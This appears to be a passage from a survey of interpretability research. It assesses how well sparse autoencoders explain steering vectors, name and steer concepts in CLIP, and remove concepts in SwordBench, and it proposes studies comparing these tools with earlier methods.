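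### When sparse autoencoders help

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to explain steering vectors by splitting them into named directions. Mayne and colleagues tried this on a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, which they computed from 340 pairs of prompts. The explanation was almost the same as the one for a vector of zeros. The strongest direction had an activation of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zero vector.

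One reason is that an autoencoder learns from whole activations, which contain a large component that is nearly always present. A steering vector is made by subtracting one average activation from another, which removes that component, so the autoencoder's built-in correction for it dominates the result. The autoencoder also allows only positive amounts of each direction. But 51.2% of the directions that were active on the prompts were more active on those without the behaviour, so the steering vector should contain negative amounts of them. Mayne and colleagues suggest splitting the activations for both prompts into directions before subtracting. Their result is a reason not to apply an autoencoder directly to a steering vector, but it is not evidence that autoencoders misdescribe ordinary activations.

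Kulkarni and colleagues measured how well each of the 65,536 units in a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations matched its name. They then fixed each unit at a chosen value while a vision-language model described a blank white picture in one word. A unit counted as good for steering if that word was close to its name. Only 18.8% of the units were above average on both measures. The figure would be about 17% if the two measures were unrelated, so a unit that matched its name well was barely more likely than others to make the model output the concept it was named for.

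The autoencoder also missed many concepts that a user might want. It covered 96% of the network dissection list, but only 73% and 55% of two longer lists related to ImageNet, even though it was trained on ImageNet pictures. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore combined it with a concept bottleneck. They removed the units that scored worst on the two measures and trained new units for concepts on a user's list that the remaining units didn't cover. This concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average. Removing the worst units raises both averages automatically, so the figures overstate what the new units added. Because the autoencoder missed so many concepts, developers may still want a list, even though the method was supposed to make lists unnecessary.

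SwordBench tests the removal of concepts from image representations. To remove a concept with direction v from a representation h, where v has length 1, Zaigrajew and colleagues subtract the part of h that lies along v:

h − (v · h)v

They then check how much accuracy a classifier loses on pictures that never had the concept, since removing it should not affect these pictures. In one test, the classifier predicts whether a face has the label "male" after they remove one of 39 other attributes. Another test uses pictures of skin lesions, with concepts such as hair or a ruler.

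In a third test, the researchers printed misleading words over photographs. They had each photograph with and without the words, so they could measure how much of the accuracy loss remained after they removed the "watermark" direction. The last column gives this share for one pair of classes, huskies and cats.

| Method | Accuracy lost, faces (points) | Accuracy lost, skin lesions (points) | Watermark damage remaining (%) |
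|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (support vector machine) | 0.02 | 1.55 | 39 |
| Difference of averages | 15.3 | 9.02 | 11 |
| The same, computed in a sparse autoencoder | 16.2 | 9.52 | 24 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 16 selected units | 0.42 | 0.72 | 65 |

The difference of averages did badly on faces, probably because the attributes overlap. In the data, 99.96% of the faces labelled "mustache" are also labelled "male", so the average difference between faces with and without a moustache includes much of the difference between men and women. Removing that average difference damages the classifier. The method worked well on the watermarks, where the two groups of pictures differed only in the words.

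A sparse autoencoder therefore helped only on the more complicated data, and only after the researchers had used labels to select its units. Even there, its advantage over the linear classifier on skin lesions was much smaller than the uncertainty. Another autoencoder method lost 0.01 points on faces, but it gave different attributes almost identical directions, so the small loss is poor evidence that it isolated the right concept.

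### Old failures in new tools

Naming units from the examples that activate them most is still unreliable. Sharkey and colleagues report that people gave very different meanings to the same directions in the language model BERT, depending on which texts the examples came from. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same problem with network dissection and TCAV when they changed the images. People can also find plausible themes for arbitrary directions.

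What a sparse autoencoder learns also depends on its training data. Those trained on general text usually had no good direction for refusing a harmful request, whereas those trained on chats did. A unit that seems to detect words beginning with "e" may also stay inactive for "elephant" because a separate "elephant" unit activates instead. Measuring how often the unit is right when it is active wouldn't reveal this exception.

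The problem of unnamed information has also returned. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. Some designs add an error term to restore the missing information, but this allows leakage again, as the residual did in post-hoc concept bottlenecks.

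Later researchers avoided some earlier mistakes. A sparse autoencoder learns from individual inputs, so it can't copy a row of class-level labels as a bird model can, although the names automatically given to its features can still be wrong. Steering tests also check whether a direction changes the output, which many early attribute studies did not do. By including prompting and word counts, Wu and colleagues compared new tools with simple alternatives that a developer would consider.

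### What would settle the question

A citation study could start with a sample of papers on steering, neuron labelling and sparse autoencoders, chosen without regard to their reference lists. For each paper, researchers would record whether it cites the closest earlier method, whether it describes the connection or tests that method as a baseline, and whether its authors came from computer vision, language research or AI safety. If people from AI safety cited the closest predecessors less often than others working on the same method, this would support Casper's claim about isolation. It wouldn't show that the isolation did any harm, because people can know a method without citing it, or rediscover it and then improve it.

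To measure how much was lost by rediscovering earlier work, researchers would have to run the old and new methods on the same models, with the same data and amount of computation. They should compare sparse autoencoders with clustering and factorisation in two tests. In the first, they would give every method labelled examples of known concepts and measure how well it detects, strengthens and removes them. In the second, they would provide no labels and measure how well each method finds concepts they had hidden in the training data. If sparse autoencoders did better only in the second test, their contribution would be finding concepts without labels. If factorisation matched them in both tests, the autoencoders' extra directions would have added little for the concepts tested.
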